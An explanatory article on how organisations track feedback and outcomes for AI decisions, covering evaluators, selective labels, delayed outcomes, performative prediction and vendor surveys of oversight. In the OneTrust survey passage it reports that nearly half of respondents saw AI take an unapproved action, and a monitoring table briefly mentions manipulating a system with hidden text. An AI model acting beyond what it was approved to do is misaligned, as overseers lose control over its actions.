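# Feedback and outcome tracking for AI decisions in organisations: who evaluates and how learning is kept

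## What counts as feedback on an AI decision?

Feedback on an AI decision is information about the decision's quality that reaches a person or system able to change future decisions. Organisations increasingly use AI to approve loans, shortlist job applicants, sort medical images and draft letters to customers, and while some have a person check every output, others check only a few or none. A clerk doing the same work gets much of this information without seeking it, because colleagues complain and angry customers call back. An AI system doesn't get feedback this way unless the organisation has built a route for it. An organisation that hands over thousands of decisions to AI can therefore stop finding out which of them were wrong.

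The requirement that somebody be able to act on the information comes from management theory. Ramaprasad (1983), in *On the definition of feedback*, defined feedback as information about the gap between the actual and desired state of something, which somebody then uses to alter the gap. By that definition, a dashboard of error rates that nobody acts on contains no feedback. This strict definition helps in a field whose methods and vocabulary are still at an early stage, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reported for the American standards institute NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

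Two invented examples illustrate the problem. A lender receives 10,000 applications a month, of which its AI system approves 6,000 and declines 4,000. The lender learns whether an approved borrower repays only after twelve months, during which the system decides another 120,000 applications. A customer-service desk sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies a month, of which 400 (4%) misstate a fact or one of the company's own rules. The desk doesn't know this error rate, because the replies look much alike and it receives few complaints.

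### The loop, step by step

Feedback on an AI decision requires a loop of seven steps. The system makes a decision, the organisation records it, and something then happens in the world (the outcome). Somebody links the outcome to the record, an evaluator judges the decision, somebody works out why it went wrong, and the organisation changes something in response. Each step depends on the ones before it, so failing at just one can stop the organisation from learning anything.

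The record has to include what the system received and produced at the time, because later reconstructions are only approximate. In *Decision Traces*, Bin Shafiq (2026) studied 10,765 sales agents whom a large insurance company had hired between 2022 and 2025. A scoring tool had rated candidates for the hiring managers, but the company introduced it to its offices in stages. He had the score that managers saw for only 714 of the 3,220 agents from 2025 whom he could evaluate, so for wider analyses he used scores that the current model had computed after the fact. Where both scores existed, they correlated closely, at 0.92, but this still left about 15% of the variation unexplained. A lender that re-scores last year's applicants with this year's model has the same problem, because the new scores may differ from those used in the original decisions.

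The organisation also has to wait for the outcome. A one-month-old loan with no missed payment isn't yet a success. Bin Shafiq faced the same difficulty with recent hires, and set aside 403 agents who had neither reached the company's sales milestone nor worked there for 122 days. Nine in ten successful agents had reached the milestone by that time. Counting the 403 as failures would have made the newest recruits look worse than they were. Some outcomes never arrive at all. The lender's 4,000 declined applicants neither repay nor default, so it observes outcomes only for the applicants it approved, a problem called selective labels.

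Organisations often don't link decisions to their outcomes. The insurer kept candidates' CVs in one system, their later sales in another and behavioural scores in a third, until Bin Shafiq joined them using a single candidate number. None of the 3,597 CV keywords that occurred often enough to test predicted sales success after he corrected for the number of tests. Of the agents whose profiles showed insurance experience, 28.0% reached the milestone, compared with 33.7% of the rest. The evidence is limited because Bin Shafiq works for the company that makes the scoring tool, and the data cover only people the insurer hired. Managers who hire someone without insurance experience usually have another reason to, so the comparison can't establish that experience hurts performance. Still, nobody could have tested whether keywords predicted sales before the records were joined. The service desk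 has the same problem linking a complaint to a bad reply when the customer phones three weeks later and the complaint gets a new ticket number.

After an outcome has been linked to a decision, someone still has to judge the outcome and then explain it. Suppose a borrower defaults. The model may have underestimated the risk, a loan officer may have raised the amount above what the model recommended, or the payment system may have collected on the wrong date. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that the action a model recommends can differ from the one somebody approves and the one that finally takes place, so nobody can attribute the result to the model alone. A lender that doesn't find out why the borrower defaulted may retrain a sound model to compensate for a careless loan officer.

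The last step is to change the system. This does not happen by itself, although people often assume it does, and the phrase "human in the loop" encourages that assumption. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), systems in use draw their inferences from earlier training, and the interactive systems that do learn from a person's corrections are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. That claim is sweeping, and a firm may well feed corrections into its next version, but somebody has to arrange it. If a supervisor corrects the same mistake in fifty drafts about warranties, the next draft will still contain it until someone alters the instructions, the reference documents or the model. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) asks that each kind of feedback go to an identified recipient. Suspected faults go to the people who build and verify the system, who check any repair before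 use, and doubts about the system's goals go to whoever has authority over those goals.

### Correct outputs, good outcomes and agreement

The judging step is the easiest to get wrong, because a correct output, a good outcome and a reviewer's agreement can all look like a good decision. An output is correct if it follows from the facts available at the time and the rules in force. An outcome is good if things turn out well afterwards. A reviewer's agreement with the system does not by itself show that the output was correct or that the outcome was good.

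When luck is involved, the outcome of a decision doesn't reliably show whether the decision was correct. Suppose a lender estimates that each of a hundred borrowers has a 5% risk of default. If the estimate is right, about five will default, and the lender made no error in approving them if it considered that risk acceptable. If twelve default, the estimate was probably too low. Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that outcomes over a run of similar decisions can correct our beliefs about probabilities, but a single outcome is little help in judging a decision whose odds we already knew.

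People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to +3 and told them to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, with every other detail the same. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 online participants, found the effect again. A lender's credit committee that reviews only defaulted loans is exposed to the same bias.

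Errors can also go unnoticed by chance. If the desk wrongly tells a customer that her warranty has expired, she may pay for the repair and never write again. The ticket then closes, and if the desk counts closed tickets, it records the reply as a success. Closed tickets are a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for the outcome that matters.

Agreement is even easier to get. A reviewer at the desk who approves every draft unread agrees with the system 100% of the time and is right 96% of the time, but misses all 400 wrong replies.

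Accuracy scores can have the same weakness. Developers calculate them by comparing a system's outputs with labels, the recorded answers that count as right, which they often call "ground truth". Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) explain in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* that this term ordinarily means information that objective evidence has shown to be true, but in AI it means the data a system learns from. If the labels are experts' opinions, the score measures agreement with those experts.

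In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe a hospital they observed for eleven months, where radiology managers were considering five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy against expert labels, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them out. One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists use different reference atlases for this task, the same radiologist may give different answers on different days, and no further test settles who is right. The study covers one hospital in 2019 and the tools are now old, but a stronger model would still be scored against the same doubtful labels.

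### Five arrangements of evaluation

Baron and Hershey sort the information behind a decision by whether only the decision-maker has it, only the judge has it, or both do. They meant this split for people judging people, but it also works well for the five arrangements an organisation can choose from when deciding who should judge an AI's decisions.

| Arrangement | Who judges | Information available | Usually missing |
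|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The system that produced the output also scores it | The input and instructions behind the output | The outcome, and anything else the system lacked the first time |
| AI judge | A separate model, or a separate call to the same model | Whatever the organisation supplies, typically the input, the output and a written standard | The outcome and the person's circumstances, unless somebody adds them |
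| Human supervisor | A member of staff, before or after the output takes effect | The case file, the output, and practical knowledge of the work | The outcome, if the check comes first; often time |
| Independent auditor | Someone with no part in building or running the system | Records of many cases, and outcomes where the organisation has linked them | Whatever nobody recorded |
| Affected person | The applicant or customer, through a complaint or appeal | Their own circumstances and what happened to them afterwards | Other people's cases, and often the reasons for the decision |

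Suppose a loan application names an employer that the applicant left a year ago. An AI evaluating its own decision has only the file to go on, and an AI judge normally reads the same file, so either may catch a reasoning error but miss the outdated employer. The applicant would notice it at once, but she can't tell whether the lender approved other people with files like hers, which an auditor with a few thousand records can check. A customer who is told the wrong returns policy, however, may simply believe it, while an experienced supervisor would notice the error.

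Auditors depend heavily on the records other people keep. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype for assessment by outsiders, in which the assessor asks whether the team has documented its processes and outcomes during deployment, and whether the people concerned have an easily accessible way to give their opinion. If an organisation has done neither, its auditor can note that both are missing but has little else to examine.

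### Learning, and learning the wrong thing

In their research review *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) describe organisations as learning when they turn inferences from their history into routines, such as rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. These routines remain after the people who shaped them leave. Correcting one decision is therefore not yet organisational learning. If a supervisor notices that the system confuses two warranty schemes and fixes each draft without telling anyone, she takes that knowledge with her when she leaves.

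The best-known distinction in the subject is between single-loop and double-loop learning. Argyris and Schon's *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* defines single-loop learning as a change in an organisation's strategies, or the assumptions under them, that leaves its values and standards of performance the same. In double-loop learning, the values and standards change too. A common shorthand differs slightly, with single-loop learning correcting an action and double-loop learning revising the assumption behind it. Under Argyris and Schon's definition, a lender that raises its cut-off score because too many loans default is doing single-loop learning. If it also drops its belief that long employment predicts repayment, the learning is still single-loop, because the target default rate hasn't changed. Double-loop learning begins when someone asks whether a low default rate is the right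 target, given that the lender can reach it by refusing good borrowers.

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, compares the single loop to a thermostat that holds a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the double loop to a thermostat that questions the setting. He thought that information systems, quality controls and even the audits of quality controls were designed for the single loop. His example is a newspaper whose rival senior managers insisted that a better financial information system would solve their problems. A year after they got one, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden within the new system. This is one anecdote, from the adviser who had doubted the plan, but it is probably relevant to anyone about to buy a monitoring dashboard.

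Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, observe that organisations tend to record each AI incident as another prohibition. In their example, which would suit the service desk, a policy requires the system to empathise with upset customers before it discusses a solution, and repeated sympathy infuriates a customer who wanted to know the amount of her refund. The quick patch is a rule against too much empathy. Li and Zhao would instead record that the system misjudged what the customer needed, so that it checks for this next time. They offer this as a method for others to test. It seems a better repair than the prohibition, though it too is single-loop by Argyris and Schon's definition, since the desk's idea of good service hasn't changed.

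An organisation can make many small repairs without improving overall. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026), in *Do projects learn across space and time?*, found no sustained reduction in the cost overruns of the Olympic Games between 1960 and 2024, despite ample evidence that organisers had learned tactical lessons. The Games are an extreme case, because a new committee in a new city runs each one and then disbands. A lender has more continuity, so it has less excuse for not improving.

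People can also learn false lessons from experience. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about what caused the result. In a boom, for example, nearly everyone repays, so almost any lending policy looks sound and the lender credits its model. A related danger is the competency trap, in which a team that has spent a year refining its instructions for one system gets better results from it than from a superior system it has barely tried. The team therefore never gains enough experience with the superior system to switch.

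Chance alone can produce a superstitious belief that a change worked. Suppose a supervisor reads 100 randomly chosen replies each month, and the true error rate stays at 4%. She will find six or more wrong replies in about one month out of five, and two or fewer in nearly one out of four. If she rewrites the system's instructions after a bad month, the next month will probably look better whether or not the rewrite did anything. Levitt and March advise making fewer or smaller changes in such situations, so that there is time to see what each one does. They acknowledge that an organisation that keeps one arrangement for longer learns less about the alternatives.

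## Who evaluates AI decisions in organisations today?

Most of the evidence on who evaluates AI decisions comes from surveys in which managers describe their own companies. One of the largest covers 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed them in August and September 2026 for Avanade, which sells AI services. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. It also reports that 45% believed their staff use AI output without checking it, and 37% said AI had created confusion about who owns a decision. The article gives these last two figures directly after others about companies that adopted AI quickly,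 so they may describe only that group.

The range of 54% to 59% combines two different arrangements, which The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy*, published in November 2026, separates for generative AI. Across all the surveyed markets, 19% said it completes a process from beginning to end without routine approval, while 29% said somebody must explicitly approve before it acts. If the 54% for standalone generative tools comes from the same question, subtracting the 19% leaves about 35% with systems that act within set rules without routine review, though someone may still check them. The service desk would belong in this group if it sent its drafts automatically and a supervisor read 100 of them each month.

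All of these figures are managers' beliefs about their own teams. A manager who doesn't know that the quality department samples the AI's work will overstate how freely the AI acts, and one who wrongly assumes that staff read every draft will understate it. Avanade also has a commercial interest in the answers. MicroScope's *Familiarity with Copilot helping users accept AI* describes it as a Microsoft partner, and Avanade gains if readers conclude that their competitors use AI widely and that their own controls need improving.

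Differently worded survey questions produce very different numbers. HFS Research (2026), an analyst firm, reported that only 7% of 505 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, ran AI with high autonomy in critical workflows. This is compatible with Avanade's survey, because AI can also act without review in work that isn't critical, such as answering questions about opening hours. Neither survey measures the share of AI decisions that go unchecked. Both count respondents, so a company with ten unreviewed decisions a month counts as much as one with 10,000.

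### Who is responsible for checking

OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, publishes an annual survey that covers responsibility more directly. In the 2026 edition, only 5% of respondents said coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of an AI system, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved*. While 47% said their organisations encourage AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over several steps) with controls in place, another 40% said theirs encourage them while controls are still being developed. Nearly half reported at least one incident in the past year in which AI took an unapproved action. The article does not include the number of respondents or the interview dates. *OneTrust Research & Product Updates Show Need for AI Governance*, a Channel Insider article that also announced new OneTrust products,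 reported that the 2025 edition covered 1,250 governance executives in North America and Europe.

Other vendors report similar confusion. Optro (2026), which also sells governance software, surveyed over 800 people who manage risk, compliance or IT and found that no function held more than 25% of the responsibility for AI governance. Each company may split the work among several departments, or each may give it to one department but choose a different one. Only the first arrangement would leave a lender unsure who should investigate a bad loan. In a February 2026 poll by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), 500 leaders of US technology businesses reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight.

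The surveys agree, but OneTrust, Optro and EY all sell help with the problem they describe, and none of them inspected a respondent's records. Their results make it plausible that responsibility is unclear in many large companies, but don't strongly confirm it. I would put little weight on the exact percentages.

### How teams evaluate their systems

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on people who build these systems, based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use. Several technology companies supported the work with gifts, and some of the researchers work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

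Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method, so their answers don't show that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, as the paper claims. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and through events for people who build agents. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share using human evaluation could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. The researchers themselves warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

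"Human evaluation" is also a broad category here, covering experts who help build a test before launch, engineers who approve an action before it takes effect, and end users who check the answers they receive. The desk could truthfully report using human evaluation even if its customers were the only human evaluators.

In the interviews, every team that used an AI judge combined it with human review. Typically, the judge scored its confidence in each output, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without such a sample, the desk's supervisors would miss wrong replies that the judge had rated highly.

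Fifteen of the 20 teams worked without a benchmark (a prepared set of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compare two versions of a system. The other five built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with the software or staff it might replace. Without this comparison, a lender may know the default rate on loans its AI system approved but not whether its loan officers did better.

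Evidence from hospitals is more specific. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses a survey in which hospitals reported how much of their predictive AI, such as models that estimate a patient's risk of deterioration, had been evaluated on local data. Local data matter because a model that works on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's. The survey had separate questions about accuracy, bias and monitoring after introduction, which is better than asking only whether "oversight" exists. But the researchers counted a hospital as performing an evaluation if it covered most or all of its predictive AI, so a hospital could qualify even if it had several untested models or kept using a model it had found to be poor.

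Questions about predictive AI also miss generative AI, which US hospitals now use more widely. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to an American Hospital Association survey that ran from April to October 2025. This matters for evaluation because a hospital can compare a predicted readmission with whether the patient came back, but generated text, such as a draft reply to a patient, usually has no later event to compare it with.

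### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues studied why organisations find monitoring difficult. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside specialists and one for 157 people with NIST's AI Consortium. That makes 216 people, although elsewhere they report a total of over 250, including about 200 outside experts. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way. The examples below apply these categories to the lender and the service desk.

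| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do borrowers whom the lender's system rates as safe still repay? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Do the desk's drafts arrive on time on a busy day? |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's interactions with the system | Do customers understand the replies? |
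| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Can an applicant manipulate the lender's system with hidden text? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the lender give applicants the explanations it owes them? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Do many lenders with the same model refuse the same people? |

The six categories help in reading the surveys because a manager who answers "yes" to a question about monitoring may mean any of them. A company can monitor its AI constantly and still get no feedback on the AI's decisions. For example, if the desk measures response times and blocks attacks, it has operational and security monitoring, but it can still send 400 wrong replies a month.

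Workshop participants did not agree on who should monitor. They asked who is responsible for putting incidents right and who can act on what a monitor finds. They also wanted to spare end users from checking outputs, and complained that evaluations by outsiders are often one-off. Rao and colleagues left these issues open.

The most basic obstacle was a lack of ground truth. Participants had too few good datasets to check outputs against, and according to the literature, labels for deployed systems are often late, expensive or unavailable. User feedback can't easily replace them. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, which would bias the desk's view of its replies.

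Participants repeatedly raised the cost of monitoring, which takes computing power and staff time, especially for agents that work through long tasks. They said some organisations may avoid monitoring for that reason. Companies also struggle to hire people who know what to measure. One participant warned that an organisation without enough experts could have blind spots and become overconfident.

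Incentives made this worse, because suppliers have little reason to build monitoring features if customers won't pay for them, and participants saw few rewards for reporting incidents. Some participants described developers who want to "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences. Paperwork can also cause delays, and one participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study.

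The workshops can't show how common these problems are. Rao and colleagues counted comments, and a talkative group can make many comments about a rare problem. They also invited only people with insight into monitoring to the smaller workshops, so companies that do no monitoring probably contributed little. Still, the participants had direct experience of the work, and their complaints about missing labels match what Pan and colleagues heard from development teams.

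### What the provider and the deployer each know

Even with enough money and motivation, neither the provider that supplies an AI system nor the deployer that uses it has all the information needed to evaluate its decisions. The provider can know what data it trained the model on and what changed between versions, while the deployer can see the cases the system handles and, if it keeps track, what happened afterwards. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, developers don't know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it learns. Deployers complained that they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data.

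Suppose the lender buys its scoring model, the provider releases a new version in March, and defaults among borrowers approved that month are unusually high. The provider knows what it changed but doesn't see repayments, while the lender sees repayments but may not know the model changed and could easily blame the economy. Each needs information from the other to connect the new version to the defaults.

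Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, so a newer model can break a working agent. Some teams therefore kept the old model running alongside the new one.

Deployers and providers can both have good reasons to withhold information. A deployer's logs may contain personal data that it can't lawfully share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers privacy. Providers also protect trade secrets and worry that disclosure will expose them to lawsuits. Pan and colleagues describe a team that handles medical records and has a contract that stops the model provider from training on its data. This protects patients, but it also prevents the provider from training its model on clinicians' corrections. The deployer has to use those corrections itself, for instance by changing its instructions to the model.

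Employees who use personal AI accounts can leave even the deployer without its part of the information. If an employee drafts a reply to a customer this way, her employer may have no record that AI was involved, and the provider has no link to the customer's later complaint.

### Whether the checks work

A survey can show that a company has a check without showing that the check finds anything. If the desk is asked whether a person reviews its replies, it will say yes whether that person catches 300 of the 400 wrong ones or none.

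In the largest recent survey of controls on agents, EY (2026) worked with Oxford Economics to question 1,754 senior leaders in July and August 2026, all at organisations that use agents. Of these organisations, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. While 62% of respondents said capable human judgment covers most or all of their agents, only 23% said they apply it consistently to every agent. Just over half (52%) monitor most or all of their agents live. EY acknowledges that it did not assess whether any of these controls are effective.

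In the same survey, EY singled out the 6% of organisations that reported being able to monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. Among organisations that had noticed an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those reporting this ability said they stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. The gap might reflect better controls, more optimistic respondents or poorer detection, since an organisation that overlooks its hardest cases can honestly claim to have stopped every error it knows about.

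Business leaders' confidence in their AI controls is a poor substitute for testing them. AvePoint, which sells software for controlling data, and Osterman Research surveyed 750 business leaders about unauthorised access to data through AI. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 72% of those who felt "very confident" that they could prevent such access had experienced an incident in the past twelve months. The figure was 62% among the "extremely confident", so their confidence may have had some basis. Security incidents like these tend to be easier to discover than a wrongly declined loan.

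## Why do the outcomes of AI decisions go unseen?

A lender can't tell which loans it wrongly declined, because declined applicants never get the chance to repay. This is known as the selective labels problem. When an organisation does receive an outcome, it may come too late to be much use, or the decision itself may have changed it. Many organisations avoid these difficulties by measuring something easier, which can mislead them in a different way.

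### The loans a lender never makes

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates selective labels with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him, so nobody can check a prediction about a defendant who stayed in jail. The released defendants also aren't a random sample, because the judge chose them.

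The lender has the same problem. Of the 6,000 applicants it approves each month, 300 default and 5,700 repay, so 95% of the decisions it can check were correct. It can't work out its accuracy over all 10,000 applications because it doesn't know how many of the 4,000 applicants it declined would have repaid and were therefore declined in error.

| Declined applicants who would have repaid | Correct decisions | True accuracy |
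|---|---|---|
| None | 5,700 + 4,000 = 9,700 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 5,700 + 1,000 = 6,700 | 67% |
| All 4,000 | 5,700 + 0 = 5,700 | 57% |

Without that knowledge, the lender can say only that its true accuracy is between 57% and 97%. The range is 40 points wide because the lender declines 40% of applicants. Ten years of records at the same rates would give the lender a very precise default rate but wouldn't narrow the range.

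Visible accuracy can rise while true accuracy falls. Suppose the lender becomes stricter and approves 5,000 applicants instead of 6,000, and 150 of them default. Its visible accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. The 1,000 people it newly declines include 850 who would have repaid. If 3,000 of the 4,000 it declined before would also have repaid, true accuracy falls from 67% to 60%.

These percentages give both kinds of error equal weight, which few lenders would. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses four. If 3,000 of the 4,000 declined applicants would have repaid, lending to all of them would have earned 3,000 units and lost 4,000, so the lender was right to decline them as a group. If 3,600 would have repaid, lending to all of them would have earned 3,600 units and lost 1,600. The lender can't tell from its own records which case it is in.

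### Why retraining may not help

Regularly retraining a lender's model on new repayments does not solve this, because those repayments come only from people the lender approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of outcome Y for somebody with characteristics X whom the decision-maker let through (D = 1). The lender wants P(Y | X), the probability for anyone with those characteristics.

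The two probabilities can differ a lot if the people who made the earlier decisions knew something that isn't in the data. For example, a loan officer might have approved a few applicants without a steady income because each had a wealthy parent willing to help. If they all repaid, a model trained on these records, which don't mention the parents, may rate the next applicant without a steady income as safe.

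Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the missing ones. If the lender approved one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant of that kind would count ten times. The method doesn't help with the wealthy parents, because nobody recorded them. It also requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that decision-makers refuse some kinds of people every time. Their example is New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. Similarly, a lender with a fixed cut-off score has no repayments from people below it, so it has nothing to weight.

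De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this problem in records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Only calls that a worker had sent for investigation had a record of whether the child was later placed outside the home. A model trained on the investigated cases rated calls that workers would confidently have dismissed as fairly low risk, so the researchers found little sign of the problem. When they altered the data so that workers were always right to dismiss such calls, the model's predictions for those calls were poor. They could detect this failure only by including dismissed calls in the test, because the model appeared to perform well on the investigated cases alone.

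Retraining can also push a model in the wrong direction. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that if a lender retrains its model only on approved borrowers, the model can end up as far as possible from the one it would have reached with everybody's outcome. In their example, every applicant would repay. One in ten has a characteristic x = 1, and the other nine have x = −1. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. Each applicant's score is θ times x, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least zero.

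Training chooses the θ with the lowest average loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened. For an applicant who repays, the loss is log(1 + e^(−θx)). If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the average would be:

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

This average rises with θ. Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1, where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every permitted θ. The best choice is therefore θ = 0, which gives everyone a score of zero and, under the lender's rule, a loan.

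Suppose the lender starts with any θ above zero. Applicants with x = −1 score below zero, so the lender declines nine out of ten people and sees repayments only from those with x = 1. The average loss in these records is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining moves θ to B, the opposite end of the range from the right answer. The lender still approves one applicant in ten, and they all repay, so its accuracy is 100% on the outcomes it sees but only 10% across all applicants. Retraining again on the same kind of records would produce the same model.

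This example shows that retraining alone can't be relied on to correct the error. It is a worst case with a deliberately tiny model, so we can't infer from it how inaccurate a real lender's model would become. The applicants never change their behaviour, so the harm comes entirely from the missing outcomes. The lender would have found the mistake by approving even a few people below its cut-off.

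### Outcomes that arrive late

Even for approved borrowers, the lender has to wait twelve months for results. If a fault enters the system in January, the lender will have approved about 72,000 people with the faulty system before January's results are complete. Some organisations wait longer. For the hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether a child was placed outside the home within 730 days of the call. A customer of the service desk may not discover that it misinformed her about her warranty until her washing machine breaks down three years later.

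Early results can be worse than none if people read them carelessly. Suppose a lender makes 6,000 loans each month, and 300 of them eventually default, 100 in the first four months. A manager who checks a new model after four months sees a default rate of 1.7%, compares it with last year's final 5%, and concludes that the model has cut defaults by two-thirds, when nothing has changed. She should have compared loans of the same age. Counting only finished loans would mislead her the other way, because at four months nearly all the finished loans are defaults, while the borrowers who will repay are still paying.

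### Decisions that change the outcome

A decision about a person often affects what that person does next. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term performative prediction for cases in which using a model changes the population it makes predictions about. If applicants hear that a lender favours people who have spent two years in the same job, some will exaggerate how long they have been in theirs. Others may stay longer, and perhaps become better able to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish these two responses because the first changes only what the lender sees, while the second can also change whether the applicant repays.

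Each new model may therefore produce a new population, giving the lender a reason to train another model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough. Valdrighi and colleagues restate this condition as εβ/γ < 1. The term ε limits how far the population shifts when the model changes, β limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, five rounds leave no more than 1/32 of the original distance.

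The stable model is the best one for the population it has produced. A different model might have produced a better population, so stability doesn't guarantee that the lender is doing well. The theorem also assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome, but the lender doesn't.

In hospitals, clinicians act on a model's warning to prevent the event it predicts. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the better a model and the treatment that follows from it, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians see a high risk and give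 fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The record then shows a warning followed by no event, just as it would after a false alarm.

Suppose the model warns about 100 patients, each of whom has a 50% risk without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. About 25 patients have the event instead of 50, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. The other 75 warnings look like false alarms, but treatment prevented the event in about 25 of those patients, and nobody can tell which ones. If the treatment always worked, all 100 warnings would look false.

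The hospital might respond by damaging a good model. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose trust in it and stop using it. Engineers could also retrain it on the treated patients, whose records show worrying signs followed by good results, and end up with a model that gives fewer warnings. The original developers used data from patients whom no model had flagged. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* identifies this difference as a reason why predictions can stop being accurate once a hospital uses them. Using one model can also affect the later performance of others. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, researchers there and at the Icahn School of Medicine studied these effects and found that the resulting changes in care can undermine the assumptions on which developers trained the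 models.

A hospital shouldn't attribute every poor score to successful treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A patient who develops sepsis without a warning is a miss, regardless of how treatment affected other patients. But the percentage of misses can overstate the model's failures if some warnings worked, because patients whose sepsis clinicians prevented don't count among the cases the model caught.

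Acting on a prediction can also make a bad model look good. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide which patients with failing lungs get ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Under the hospital's rule, patients with a predicted survival chance below 10% don't get it. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so she doesn't get ECMO and dies. After engineers retrain the model on deaths like hers, it predicts 0% for the next such patient. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital won't find out whether it now helps these patients. If the lender charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it rates as risky, some may default because of the higher payments, which would make the rating look correct.

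Liu and colleagues argue that organisations should evaluate how a model affects decisions and outcomes as well as how accurately it predicts. An accurate model may not improve outcomes. An observational study of a system that predicts which Wisconsin pupils will drop out of school suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University found that it raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The researchers could measure this effect because they could compare students who got the advising with students who did not.

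### Counting something easier

When the outcome that matters is missing or late, organisations tend to rely on proxy measures, such as the service desk's closed tickets. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ground(less) Truth* that models often predict proxies too. A hospital may care about medical need but predict the cost of care, and an employer may care about job performance but predict supervisors' reviews. A proxy can also move in the opposite direction from the real goal. If a treatment programme improves a patient's health but raises her medical costs, a hospital that judges the programme by cost would record it as a failure.

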